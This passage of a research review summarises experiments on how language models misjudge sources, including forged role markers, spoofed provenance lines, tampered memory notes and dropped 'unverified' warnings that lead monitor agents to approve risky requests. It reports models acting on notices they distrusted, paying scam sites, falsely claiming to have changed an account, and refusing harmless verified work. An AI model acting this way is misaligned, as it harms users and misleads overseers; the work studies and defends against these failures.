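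The average combines quite different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of influence, based on how far the estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. Four equally influential sources would have 25% each. Averaging their results across the six models gives these shares for the analyst:

| Scenario | Method only | Method and valid statistics | Method and impossible statistics |
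|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, the impossible interval added about 30% as much influence as the valid one. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.4, it added one percentage point or nothing. In the other two scenarios, the flawed statistics were slightly more persuasive than the valid ones. These shares cover every pattern of agreement among the sources, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74% figure. They do show that that figure doesn't apply equally to every flaw.

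A similar difference appeared when the models chose the most credible source. Opus chose the retention analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, 98% with a valid interval and 52% with the impossible one. In the disease scenario, it always chose the analyst when the correlation was 0.97. The strongest models could therefore at least sometimes penalise an obvious contradiction, but a less obvious one still made the source more attractive.

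Pradhan and Goley also varied whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest, which changed the analyst's weight by an average of only 0.02. This small change is weak evidence that models ignore sources' motives, because many of the disclosures were indirect. For example, the disease analyst's supposed conflict was that the same model had predicted an earlier surge two weeks ahead of official surveillance, which a reader could easily take as a recommendation.

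### Finding a flaw and acting on it

To see whether the models could recognise the flaws at all, Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. They then used another model to examine the reasoning that the assistants produced in the full conversation. The table shows the range across models:

| Scenario | Identified the flaw in the message alone | Questioned the statistic in the conversation | Still endorsed the analyst after questioning it |
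|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 12–29% | 48–77% |
| Advertising returns | 0–23% | 1–5% | 84–96% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 1–6% | 32–96% |

GPT 5.4 appears only in the first column of results because its reasoning is hidden. It usually missed the disease flaw, which the other five models identified at least 75% of the time.

Most models couldn't find the flaw in the advertising scenario even when asked to look, so those results provide little evidence about whether models fail to use what they know. The disease scenario is more informative. Most models recognised that a correlation of 0.97 was suspicious, yet in the conversation they rarely questioned it and relied more on the analyst because of it.

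The two tasks differed in their instructions as well as in the number of sources. The review prompt told the model to look for statistical problems, and with that prompt all six models also criticised every valid claim. In the conversation, the model only had to give an estimate. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the model was not asked to check the claims. The prompting trials in a later section address this possibility.

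The reasoning records are also an imperfect measure of what the models noticed. One of the researchers labelled 100 of them, and agreement with the judge on whether a model had questioned a source was only 0.46 (kappa). The researcher found 11 cases that the judge had missed, and the judge flagged 8 that the researcher had not. These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are too small to explain a gap between 95% and 29%.

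Models that noticed a problem often followed the analyst anyway. In one retention trial, Opus said the analyst's confidence interval seemed unrealistically narrow. It still described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval", and adopted it exactly. When Opus saw the message alone, it calculated that the interval was about 50 times too narrow.

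Endorsing a source after finding a flaw isn't always a mistake, however. An adviser might decide that the interval is a typing error, disregard it and still prefer the analyst's method to a partner's guess. That would fit Opus's influence share in the retention scenario, which was 60% both with no statistics and with impossible ones.

Pradhan and Goley repeated the experiment on four models with reasoning turned off. Whether or not they reasoned before answering, the models gave similar weight to valid and impossible statistics and much less weight to unsuitable jargon.

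### What the models represent internally

Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to try to tell two kinds of text apart. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by learning the vocabulary of a single topic.

A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the task worked across scenarios, with an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo (0.5 is chance). A probe for whether the statistics were valid scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in the full conversation. The models appear to have a general internal signal for an appropriate, scientific-sounding method, but no comparable signal for whether the numbers make sense.

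When the models read only the analyst's message, the probes for valid numbers scored much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley conclude that combining several sources suppresses the signal. But their scoring counts a consistently wrong probe as a success, because it still separates the two groups. A probe trained on disease prevalence and tested on customer retention got every comparison backwards, so it had evidently not learned a general sign that a number was impossible.

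The probes may instead have detected how the numbers looked. The flawed messages about retention and advertising both contained tiny p-values with long strings of zeros, while the flawed disease message only replaced 0.71 with 0.97. Some information about the numbers also remained in the full conversation, where an OLMo probe trained and tested on the retention scenario still identified the impossible interval almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. However, probes trained on one kind of flaw fell to chance at recognising another.

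A further experiment tested whether the analyst's wording drove the estimate. The researchers scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the wording, then restored it one layer at a time to see when the original answer returned. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical patterns, which suggests that Qwen processed them in much the same way. The wording had a strong effect when the analyst appeared alone and almost none when two other sources agreed. The researchers made Qwen answer without reasoning first, so the results may not fully describe what happens when it reasons at length.

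The researchers also compared versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. Between the first and last stages of fine-tuning, the difference in source weight between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Pradhan and Goley suggest this is because published statistics are nearly always consistent with the study that produced them, so models get little practice at spotting inconsistent ones.

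## Experiments on disputes with users and on actions

When Claude Opus 4.5 called a confidence interval suspicious and then adopted the figure that the interval supported, the only harm was a poor estimate. Many advisers can now send payments, fill in forms and change account details. For these advisers, it matters whether a model that gives way in an argument also gives way when it has to act, and whether a model that says it distrusts a message is any less likely to follow the message's instructions.

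### Users who are right and users who are wrong

*Correction or Manipulation?* staged about 23,000 disputes between simulated users and seven models over questions in law, health, business, computer science, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Each model first answered every question four times, and the study kept the questions that model got consistently right or consistently wrong. The simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the correct answer if it had been wrong.

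Each user applied one kind of pressure. Some said only that the answer was wrong. Others claimed expertise, which ranged from working in the field to being a recognised authority in it. The rest cited a textbook or repeated the same sentence up to five times. None gave a reason. Apart from the name of the textbook, the wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong.

The two GPT-6 models abandoned a correct answer in 3–25% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure. The range was 53–81% for the three Ministral models, 55–97% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 96–100% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama is more than 20 times the size of the smallest Ministral, so a larger model isn't necessarily harder to sway. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when asked to double-check, so the chance to reconsider doesn't by itself explain why it gave way under pressure.

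When the user was right, the GPT-6 models accepted the correction 40–83% of the time, and the other five models did so at least 79% of the time. The GPT-6 models were the best at distinguishing correct users from incorrect ones, with a d' of 1.5–1.8, though a test with only correct users would have ranked them last. DeepSeek and the Ministral models had a d' below 0.9, and Llama yielded to users too often for its d' to be measured. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna changed its answer 6.7% of the time if they were wrong and 60.8% if they were right. Ministral 3 3B did so 62.0% and 87.6% of the time, respectively.

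### Textbooks the models could not open

Citing a textbook made most models readier to give way. These are the shares of conversations in which they did so:

| Model | Wrong user, no citation | Wrong user, invented textbook | Right user, no citation | Right user, real textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 14.0% | 39.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 97.3% | 79.1% | 92.7% |
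| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The columns without a citation include some users who gave an identity, such as student or manager, but the researchers left those users out when they tested the effect of citations. A citation lowered the threshold for giving way (c) in every model except Ministral 3 3B and Llama, which had almost no room to give way more often. Discernment fell in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models.

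The main flaw in this comparison is that the cited books were invented only when the user was wrong. This should have helped the models. If they had recognised the real books, which included standard texts such as *Gray's Anatomy for Students*, those books would have influenced them more than the invented ones and raised their discernment. But discernment did not improve in any model with a measurable d'. Either the models gave little weight to whether the book existed, or the citation made them less likely to recheck their answers, which hid the benefit.

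Stronger wording did little to make models give way more often. Four people rated how much pressure each statement put on the reader. As the rating rose, only Ministral 3 14B gave way more often, and the GPT-6 models gave way less often. When the pressure escalated over three messages, models were nearly always most likely to give way at the first message. Someone using a false title would therefore gain little by claiming to be a leading authority rather than a practitioner.

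The researchers then asked the models whether the user's message had changed their answer. Most models that had conceded said it had. Ministral 3 8B denied it after 30.5% of its concessions to users who were wrong and had cited no source. These figures are rough because human coders often disagreed about what an explanation meant, and some models misunderstood which message the question was about.

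### The same pressure on an account change

In a second experiment, the same seven models acted as support agents for a fictional company. They could change the email address on an account, send a verification code, or pass the request to a person. Company policy allowed an email change only if the system had reported the user's code as valid. Each conversation began with a line reporting that the code was valid, that it was invalid, or that nobody had attempted verification. The user then claimed authority, cited a source, said that everyone they had asked agreed, or repeated the request.

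The two GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 3 14B never broke the rule in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification. These five models also carried out at least 98% of verified requests, so they weren't refusing everyone. Llama made no improper account changes, even though it had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

Ministral 3 3B broke the rule in 36% of unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. These figures exclude scenarios that the model already handled wrongly without pressure. The claims of authority were irrelevant to the request, because being a board-certified specialist doesn't show that someone owns an account. In 12 of the model's 58 violations, the system had explicitly reported that the code was invalid.

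Ministral 3 8B changed accounts without verification in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused about half of the verified users. In another 20% of verified conversations, it falsely told the user that it had changed the address. Counting only violations would have made this model look fairly safe.

The perfect scores of the other five models are less certain than they would be with 960 independent conversations, because the conversations used only 30 versions of one scenario. If only the 30 versions count as independent, the upper end of a 95% interval for the violation rate is about 12%.

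### Notices that models distrust

Kanaan and colleagues gave models no such rule. Of their 196 false notices, 79 asked for payments, passwords or similar details, and 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. One notice said a bank had locked the user's account and needed a one-time code to unlock it. The model rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and the user then asked it to submit a form with the account number and code.

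The table shows how often the models took the harmful action, with and without the rating step:

| Model | All notices, after rating | Notices rated 3 or lower | All notices, no rating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% |

Four of the five models took the harmful action on most of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Across all the notices, every model except Qwen was more likely to act when its rating was higher, but this may reflect the type of action requested more than trust in the notice. After the rating step, Gemini acted on none of the requests for payments or private details but on 48% of the other notices, though it rated those only 1.70 on average. The four open models acted on 93–99% of the notices about schedules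 and procedures. Their ratings of these notices didn't reliably predict whether they would act, but they acted so often that there was little variation to predict.

Some of these actions are easier to excuse than others. A model can't tell from the text alone whether a polling place has really moved, and the user has asked for the update. If the model had rated the notice as credible, updating the calendar would have been reasonable. But it rated the notice untrustworthy, so it could at least have asked the user to confirm the change first.

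Kanaan and colleagues also tested 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages, rewritten as requests that the models could carry out. The four open models took the harmful action in 72–98% of cases, depending on the model and the source. Gemini did so for 45% of the archived claims and 5% of the text messages. The text messages are the better test because human checkers found a concrete instruction in all 50 messages they sampled, but in only 30 of 50 archived claims.

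### Why asking for a rating makes models look safer

The 15-point average rise in harmful actions without the rating step came mostly from notices involving payments or private details. Harmful actions rose 27 points for those notices and 7 points for the rest, which the models already acted on most of the time with the rating step.

A model that has just rated a notice 2 out of 7 still has that rating in its context when the user's request arrives. The rating question also suggests that the notice might be false. Both encourage caution, and both are usually missing in ordinary use. Llama 3.1 8B held back from one harmful action in four with the rating step, compared with about one in 50 without it.

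The models' stated distrust had more effect when they were reminded of it. Repeating their own rating to them just before they acted reduced harmful actions by 16 points. The gap between belief and action is therefore hard to measure in a single conversation, because asking about the belief changes the action. Testers could ask for the rating in a separate conversation, but then they couldn't be sure that the model had the same doubts when it acted.

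### The user's request and the notice's appearance

In another experiment, Kanaan and colleagues removed the direct request. Instead, the user said that a message had arrived, listed the details needed to respond and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Averaged over the five models, harmful actions fell from 73% to 40% overall, and from 67% to 27% on notices that the models distrusted. Distrust therefore reduced harmful actions more when the user left the decision to the models. But the models also completed fewer genuine tasks, by a similar proportion, so much of the change came from a general reluctance to act without clear instructions.

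In these tests, making the notices look less trustworthy affected the models' actions much less than an explicit request from the user did. The researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent language and other signs of a scam to 395 notices without changing their claims or requests. The average rating fell by almost a point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The models still acted on 65% of the altered notices that they rated 1 or 2.

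### Shopping and investing on scam websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in newer models. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then gave six models ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or signing up for a job. Every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, but the researchers had to add the sign to about half of these sites because the saved pages didn't show it.

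The models completed 94–100% of the legitimate tasks. On the scam sites, they paid the money or gave up the information in 11% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and up to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 45% of these failures, the model had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One model wrote that a site required 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid.

In separate conversations, Wu and colleagues asked the models whether each site was a scam. The models identified 97% of the scam sites, and 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. Asking separately couldn't have made the models more careful during the task, but it may have led them to look for problems they hadn't noticed before. They may therefore not have recognised those scams during the task.

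The models went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment and 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When a model expressed concern but still went ahead, it usually gave the user's request as the reason. Some models treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it. On 105 tasks, different models expressed the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

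Telling the models that payments were real and irreversible lowered the failure rate by only 1 percentage point, so they weren't being careless just because they thought the money was fake. After the warning sign appeared, the models visited an "about", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of 492 failures. The sites' forged credentials didn't appear to make the scams more effective. When Wu and colleagues removed the fake reviews, security seals and staff pages, the failure rate rose by 5 percentage points, although this may have been chance.

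*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from web searches and other tools. Here too, some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or even worked out the correct answer, but still passed the false result on to the user. They rarely mentioned the conflict. When the corrupted result came from a web search, the models adopted it 68% of the time on average.

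### Investment fraud

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, found that models resisted pressure better than people did. Seven models and 1,201 American adults advised a client on investments. Of the 12 investments, three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate and six were fraudulent or highly suspicious. The client either asked for an honest assessment or admitted they were already keen. If warned, the client pushed back, for instance by mentioning a friend's good returns or a finance worker who had thought the investment reasonable.

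In their first replies, people endorsed the six bad investments 13–14% of the time, and the models never did. After the client pushed back, 15.7–25.5% of people who had given a warning reported dropping it, depending on the investment and the client's opening. The figure for the models was 0–7.9%. The finance worker's opinion had about the same effect on the models as the other kinds of pressure.

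After the client pushed back, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger.

Greater caution explains some of the models' advantage. They endorsed 44% of the ordinary funds, while people endorsed 78%. But the models were also better at telling good investments from bad ones, with a d' of about 3.3 compared with 1.9 for people.

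These comparisons are less certain than they look because people reported for themselves whether they had endorsed an investment or given a warning, while GPT-4o judged the models' replies. When GPT-4o also judged people's written advice from conversations with keen clients, it found that 4.1–12.3% had dropped their warnings, which is closer to the models' rate. The estimate of 0% endorsement may also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 250 of the models' replies and always agreed with GPT-4o about whether they contained a warning, but it counted 50 endorsements, compared with GPT-4o's 8. The sample included ordinary and merely risky investments, so it isn't clear how many of the extra endorsements were for bad ones.

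Powdthavee also notes that the human advisers were members of the public rather than professionals. The descriptions openly stated most of the warning signs. In one description, a fund claimed 40% annual returns with no losing months, and its manager was unregistered and kept the strategy secret. A real fraudster would hide such details or invent a registration.

### Why the results differ

In the investment study, advisers gave opinions in response to questions that specifically invited them to look for red flags. The models in *ScamWorld* were also very good at identifying scams when asked to. Resisting a keen investor in conversation therefore doesn't show that a model would refuse to transfer the money when told to.

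The account test did require action, but it gave the models a clear rule and a message showing whether the user had met it, so they didn't have to decide how far to trust anyone. In the false-notice test, the user made a direct request, and the models had no rule about when to act and no way to check the claim. The scam websites fell between the two because they had a visible warning sign, but the models had no rule for how to respond to it.

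This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. Kanaan and colleagues tested none of the models used in the account test, and most of theirs were older or smaller. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Llama gave way in arguments and held firm on accounts, but only the account test had a rule, so the rule, rather than greater care with actions in general, may explain the difference. A direct test would add a verification message and a rule to the false notices, or remove both from the account test, and change nothing else.

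A forger can also imitate the verification message itself. In the account test, the line reporting the result appeared at the top of the user's message, and only a label showed that it came from the system. None of the simulated users tried typing such a line.

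## Tests with forged records of where text came from

Models receive much of their information about provenance as text alongside other text, just as they received the verification result in the account-change test.

### How a model receives provenance

The software that runs a chatbot or agent divides a conversation into messages and gives each one a role. The system message holds the operator's instructions, user messages hold what the person types, assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the results of searches and lookups. The software then joins the messages into one sequence, with reserved markers at the boundaries. Anyone who types an imitation of a marker produces ordinary text, because only the software can insert real markers. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model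 could therefore identify the role of any passage by finding the last real marker before it and reading the role beside that marker.

A message's role shows only the last step in the text's history. If a search tool returns a web page that quotes a doctor, the role shows that the text came from the tool. Any other information about its origin has to be in the text itself, such as a date, a publisher field or a wrapper describing the contents as unchecked. Saved memory may not have its own role. In an experiment in *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a memory note arrives as a user message whose first line calls it a note from an earlier session, and anyone who can write a user message can write that line.

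Laddha and colleagues note that changing a source usually changes the text's position, role and label at once. To separate these, they gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same name. When models followed one of two conflicting lines in the same message, they chose the first 72–95% of the time. Putting the lines in separate messages cut the first line's share by 20–61 percentage points. In tasks about choosing a tool or saving a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a user message that merely had the operator's label, by 6–49 points. The results show that a typed label can have more influence than a genuine role, but they don't show which sources models believe, because the tests used instructions rather than factual claims.

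Memory adds a further problem, because a saved guess can later look like a retrieved fact, as in Bronder's example of the customer's plan. If a medical assistant guesses that a user is allergic to penicillin and saves the guess, a later session may receive it in the same format as an allergy that a doctor confirmed.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a hedged finding can also lose its hedge when an agent condenses its memory. But distrusting every poorly documented memory would mean rejecting some valid ones. To separate valid memories with incomplete records from unsupported ones, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes searching the conversations from before a memory was saved for up to 12 more passages that might support it.

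### A tool result against plain text

Bronder tested whether the way a record reaches a model affects how readily the model uses it. Each conversation gave Claude Opus 5 an item with a meaningless identifier and asked for its colour code. The model could answer amber, orchid or sable, or abstain. In the first study, the user asked the model to retrieve a particular record. A planted code for the item appeared in that record, in a later statement by the assistant, or nowhere. These are the numbers of trials in which the model gave the planted code:

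| Where the code appeared | Planted code was false | Planted code was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Assistant's earlier statement | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |

Four days later, Bronder repeated the comparison between the tool result and the assistant's statement, using only false codes. Claude adopted 7 of 24 codes from the tool result and none of 24 from the statement (p = 0.0047). On this evidence, Claude seemed to treat a tool result as more authoritative than its own earlier words.

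The third study tested plain text more fairly. In the first two, the user had asked for the record but not for the assistant's statement. This time the user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. Both appeared in the same turn, and only one concerned the item in question. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in plain text.

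The earlier difference was real, but the third study overturned the obvious explanation for it. A false code was also persuasive in text that the user had told the model to read, and a tool result had no visible advantage over that text. The original comparison was with a source that Claude ignored completely, so almost any other source would have looked authoritative. However, the third study doesn't show that the two formats are equally persuasive, because both reached the maximum score of 60 out of 60, which could hide a difference between them.

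The test can't measure how well Claude tells false codes from real ones, because nothing in the conversations revealed whether a code was false. Using the only record available may have been the sensible way to complete the task, so these results don't show that Claude is gullible either.

For the same reason, the first study's false and correct codes can be counted together. Claude followed the ordinary record in 25 of 36 trials and the one marked "unchecked" in 18 of 36. The marking may have made Claude somewhat more cautious, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. The wrapper also added nine other fields and rearranged the record, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the word "unchecked".

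The number of false codes fell from 14 in the first study to 7 in the second. Bronder compared the counts with two statistical tests, which gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.02. If the correct codes from the first study are included, the counts are 25 of 36 and 7 of 24, a difference that would arise less than 1% of the time if the underlying rate were constant. The model's name and settings had stayed the same, but Bronder could not identify the exact version behind the name, and the identifiers in the records had changed. Whatever the cause, a rate measured on one day is a poor baseline for a condition tested on another, so researchers should run the conditions they want to compare over the same period, in mixed order.

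In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a checking tool that was free to use and always right, and changed other parts of the prompt too. Claude adopted a false code in none of 96 trials, some of which were controls with no code for the item. The run shows that Claude will use a good check when one is available, but not how much such a tool would help in ordinary use.

### How "unverified" disappears between agents

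Provenance records can become false without anyone forging them. In some systems, one AI agent proposes an action, a second summarises the proposal, a third stores a shortened note and a fourth, the monitor, decides whether to approve the action. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when these steps keep a claim of authorisation but drop the warning that nobody has verified it.

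Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Eleven models acted as monitors. They saw each request with no claim of authorisation, with a claim marked as unverified and attributed to another agent, with the bare claim, and with the claim marked as verified. These are the approval rates for six of the monitors:

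| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the first four monitors, removing the warning raised approval by 51.5–92.5 percentage points. They approved the bare claim about as often as the one marked verified, so they treated a claim as checked when nothing said whether it had been. Qwen2.5 3B responded to the claim and ignored the warning. A tester who measured only the effect of removing the warning would find almost no effect for Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, and might mistake them for the most robust of the six monitors.

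Hu removed the claim's attribution and the word "unverified" together, but a further test separated the two. When the claim was attributed to the requester but not described as unverified, Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the requests, so naming the source did little to replace the warning.

To measure how often warnings disappear, Hu had models summarise proposals and shorten them for storage. The summaries lost the warning outright in 10–13% of cases. The stored notes lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B kept the warning in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its stored notes, so the same model can handle provenance well in one task and badly in another. Two larger models classified the outputs and mostly agreed, but Hu did not check their labels against human ones.

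Hu then ran the whole chain with three monitors and added 16 harmless requests. With the warning intact, the monitors approved an average of 3% of the risky requests and 32% of the harmless ones. After the warning was lost through a summary and a stored note, they approved 68% of the risky requests and 100% of the harmless ones. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart (d' in signal detection theory) was about 1.4 both times, using the standard correction for the 100% rate, but their bias against approving (c) fell from about 1.2 to −1.2. The warning had made the monitors withhold approval from most requests, including harmless ones, and losing it made them approve too readily. These figures are rough because there were only 16 harmless requests.

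Hu found a similar shift with prompts from WildGuard, a publicly available safety test. An unsupported claim that a supervisor had approved the request raised the average approval rate from 16% to 30% for harmful prompts and from 51% to 73% for harmless ones.

A better summariser preserved the wording of the warning in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved many of the risky requests. One monitor's approval rate fell from 53% to 43%, and the other's from 58% to 48%. The better summariser's summaries often presented the authorisation as settled and added a vague remark about verification at the end.

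Putting the warning in a separate data field gave mixed results. After one summary, Qwen2.5 7B preserved the field in 85–88% of cases and a warning in ordinary prose in 20–25%. Llama preserved the field in 10% of cases and the prose warning in 100%. Instructions to accept only verified authorisation were also unreliable. They removed the effect for two Qwen models, strengthened it for a smaller one and made Llama reject many harmless requests whose authorisation was marked verified. Hu recommends that the surrounding software keep the verification status attached to each claim, so that the status doesn't depend on how a model rewrites the text.

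### How far an "untrusted" label reduces a source's influence

A model may still give a source some weight after receiving a warning label about it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using 450 tasks such as choosing the recipient of an email. Each prompt contained trusted evidence that determined the right answer. The researchers then added a statement that pointed to a different answer, labeled as coming from either a trusted or an untrusted source. They also gave the models a written policy that untrusted sources could not decide the answer.

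Five open models made errors an average of 6.7% of the time without the extra statement, 12.2% with a contradiction labeled trusted and 9.5% with one labeled untrusted. The untrusted label therefore removed about half of the statement's effect, when under the policy it should have removed all of it. The label's effect varied widely between models. A trusted contradiction raised Llama 3.3 70B's error rate by 8.6 percentage points, and an untrusted one raised it by 1.3. For Qwen3 30B, the label made little difference, with increases of 4.3 and 4.0 points.

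Changing only the label altered the model's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the right answer and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer. When the statement contradicted the right answer, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of answers and changed 1.2% from right to wrong.

A source's influence can also stay hidden while better evidence is available. In one task, a user asked for two checked bags, while an old note recorded a preference for four. Qwen3 4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's current request, the model chose four, and when they removed the old note as well, it returned to two. Testing only the complete prompt would have missed the note's influence. Across the tasks, the same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such errors, so the rates don't estimate how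 often agents make them in ordinary use.

A forged label can also make a source more persuasive without any improvement in the evidence. According to Laddha and colleagues, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that a note marked as a verified source overturned 45–88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models.

### When the sender can forge the label

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested warning labels on messages from one AI agent to another. The communication system checks the sender's identity outside the message text, so the receiving model sees only a written description of where the message came from. A weak label stated that the message came from another agent. A strong label also called it untrusted, and the system message repeated the warning. In half of the labelled trials, the sender added a line falsely claiming that the message came from the local user.

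The messages contained harmful requests, making this a test of prompt injection as well as forged provenance. Han ran five models from Chinese developers inside three agent programs. The table shows how often they did anything other than refuse, with 100 trials per figure:

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
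| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | not tested | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

Without the forged line, the strong label worked much better than the weak one in every program. When the line was added, the strong label lost its advantage in Claude Code but kept all of it in OpenClaw. The programs arrange the model's input differently and have different safeguards, so the experiment can't show why. The effect also varied by model. Under the strong label, the forged line raised the rate from 0% to 10% for GLM-5.3 and from 62% to 95% for Kimi K2.7 Code.

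Han tried only one forged line and did not adapt it to the models' responses, so a determined forger might succeed more often. The experiment also did not include a real message from the local user with the same line, so the results can't show whether a model that resisted the forgery had recognised it or would have ignored the real user too.

Saved memories influenced the models even more than the labels did. Across four combinations of program, label and message, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to refuse 40% of the time when it had no relevant memory. A note that a similar task had succeeded raised this to 81%, and a note that one had failed lowered it to 6%. With both notes present, the rate was 41–44%. These notes had no warning label. Someone able to alter an agent's record of past outcomes could therefore weaken its defences without forging the source of the new message.

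Strong labels could also block harmless work. OpenClaw completed every harmless task with or without the label. But when another agent asked Claude Code to register a simple calculator, the label cut GLM-5.3's completion rate from 100% to 0% and DeepSeek's from 95% to 15%. GLM refused, while Claude Code's own file protections stopped most of DeepSeek's attempts. MiniMax-M3 still completed every task.

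Like Bronder, Han found that results changed between runs. When Han repeated the unlabelled test in OpenClaw, 73% of trials ended in a complete breach, compared with 35% in Han's earlier work. Han then alternated unlabelled and weakly labelled trials within a single day. The weak label reduced the failure-to-refuse rate by 10 percentage points in OpenClaw and 17 in Claude Code, but with 30 trials per condition, either difference could have been due to chance. Part of the benefit of adding a label in the table above may therefore come from testing on different dates.

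### Asking a model who wrote a passage

Edelman and colleagues tested whether models can use the real boundary markers to identify a passage's role. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, a tool message contained text written in the style of another role. In the other, the text was random, so it gave no clue to its author, but fake boundary markers suggested the wrong role.

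Style almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation boundaries often did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with style. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they don't support a firm ranking of models. In a separate test with both false cues, five of six models carried out a forged user request at least 98% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time.

Asking a model about a suspicious passage could reveal that the model had misidentified the passage's source. With Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, this check detected every forgery in one set, with no false alarms. When the forged text also included instructions for answering such questions, the detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

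Edelman and colleagues next trained two copies of Qwen3.5 27B, each against one kind of forgery. The table shows how often the original model and the two copies identified the role correctly:

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading style | Trained against imitation boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own boundaries | 0% | 0% | 100% |
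| Imitation of other boundaries | 0% | 36% | 100% |

None of the forgeries in the test had appeared in training. Each copy had learned to resist new examples of one kind of forgery but had little or no protection against the other.

The researchers studied a possible reason in much smaller models trained from scratch. These models relied on style at first, and training against misleading style made them rely on boundaries instead, including imitation ones. The training examples contained no imitation boundaries, so a model that trusted every boundary did just as well as one that followed the safer rule of trusting only real ones. Either trained copy of Qwen would have scored 100% in an evaluation that used only the kind of forgery it had been trained on.

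## Simulations with planted articles and imitated publishers

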